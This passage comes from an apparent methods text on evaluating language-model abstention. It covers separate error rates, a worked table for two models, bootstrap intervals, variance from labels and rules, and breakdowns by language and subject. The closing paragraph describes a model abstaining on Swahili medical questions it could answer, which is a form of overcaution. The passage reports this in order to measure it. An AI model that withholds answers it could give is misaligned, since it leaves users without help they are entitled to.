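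A report should give the two kinds of error as separate rates, with their numerators and denominators, because any single score fixes a trade-off between them that the reader may not agree with. Such a report for A and B would look like this, with one forced answer per question as the reference and 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced accuracy | 75 of 100: 75% (66–82%) | 53 of 100: 53% (43–63%) |
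| Wrong answers to unknown questions | 20 of 25: 80% (61–91%) | 20 of 47: 43% (30–57%) |
| Abstentions on known questions | 25 of 75: 33% (24–45%) | 3 of 53: 6% (2–15%) |
| Score at penalties of 1, 3 and 9 | 30, −10, −130 | 30, −10, −130 |

The intervals are wide because only 25 of the 100 questions are ones A doesn't know. When a system gets the same questions under two conditions, an interval for the difference is more informative than a separate interval for each condition. Setiawan computed such intervals by resampling the questions 10,000 times. Under the instruction to abstain, Phi's answer rate on 202 questions was 42.1 points higher when passages were misleading than when they were missing, with an interval of 35 to 49 points.

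These intervals account only for chance in which questions were sampled. Jackson and colleagues report that net scores barely changed across ten runs of the full test, but this tests only the effect of randomness in the models' replies and the grading. Neither figure accounts for wrong labels or the choice of rule. With 6,000 questions in the same proportions, the interval for A's recall would be only about 1.4 points on either side, but the recall itself would still range from 64% to 81% across the three rules for "known". An evaluator should therefore report the result under at least one stricter and one more generous rule, along with the bound from the label audit.

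Totals can also hide differences between groups of users. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* recommends breaking down both abstention rates and accuracy on answered questions by language and subject. A model that abstains more on medical questions in Swahili may know less about medicine in that language. But if the questions are no harder than those in other languages and the model's answers are just as accurate, Swahili speakers are losing answers the model could have given them.
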